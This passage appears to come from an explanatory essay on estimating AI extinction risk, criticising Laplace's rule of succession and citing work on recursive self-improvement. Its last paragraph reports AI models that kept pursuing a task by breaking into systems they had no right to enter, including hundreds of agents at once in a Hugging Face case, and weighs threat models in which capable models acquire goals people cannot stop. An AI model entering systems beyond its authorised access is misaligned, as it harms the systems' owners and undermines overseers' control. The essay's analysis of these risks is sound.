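Counting past cases doesn't work as a check on extinction risk, because the result depends on which period is counted. Laplace's rule of succession says that if something has never happened in n periods, the chance of it happening in the next one is 1 in n + 2. Humans have survived at least 100 centuries, so the rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at about 1% at most. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls this figure naive, because the main dangers now come from people's own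 activities. Those centuries contained no advanced AI, but counting only the four years since ChatGPT appeared would give a 1-in-6 chance of extinction in the next year, which is absurd.

The number therefore has to come from an argument about how AI will develop, and there is little theory to support one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes if AI systems design their successors.

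The break-ins bear on part of that argument. They show that some models will continue a task even when it takes them into systems they have no right to enter, and the Hugging Face case shows that hundreds of agents can do so at once. But the models that Anthropic investigated ran without their usual safeguards, and the company found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. Two people can accept every fact in Anthropic's report and still put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 0.1%. The higher estimate depends on the claim that more capable models will acquire such goals and people won't be able to stop them, and the lower one on the claim that safeguards will improve faster than the models do.
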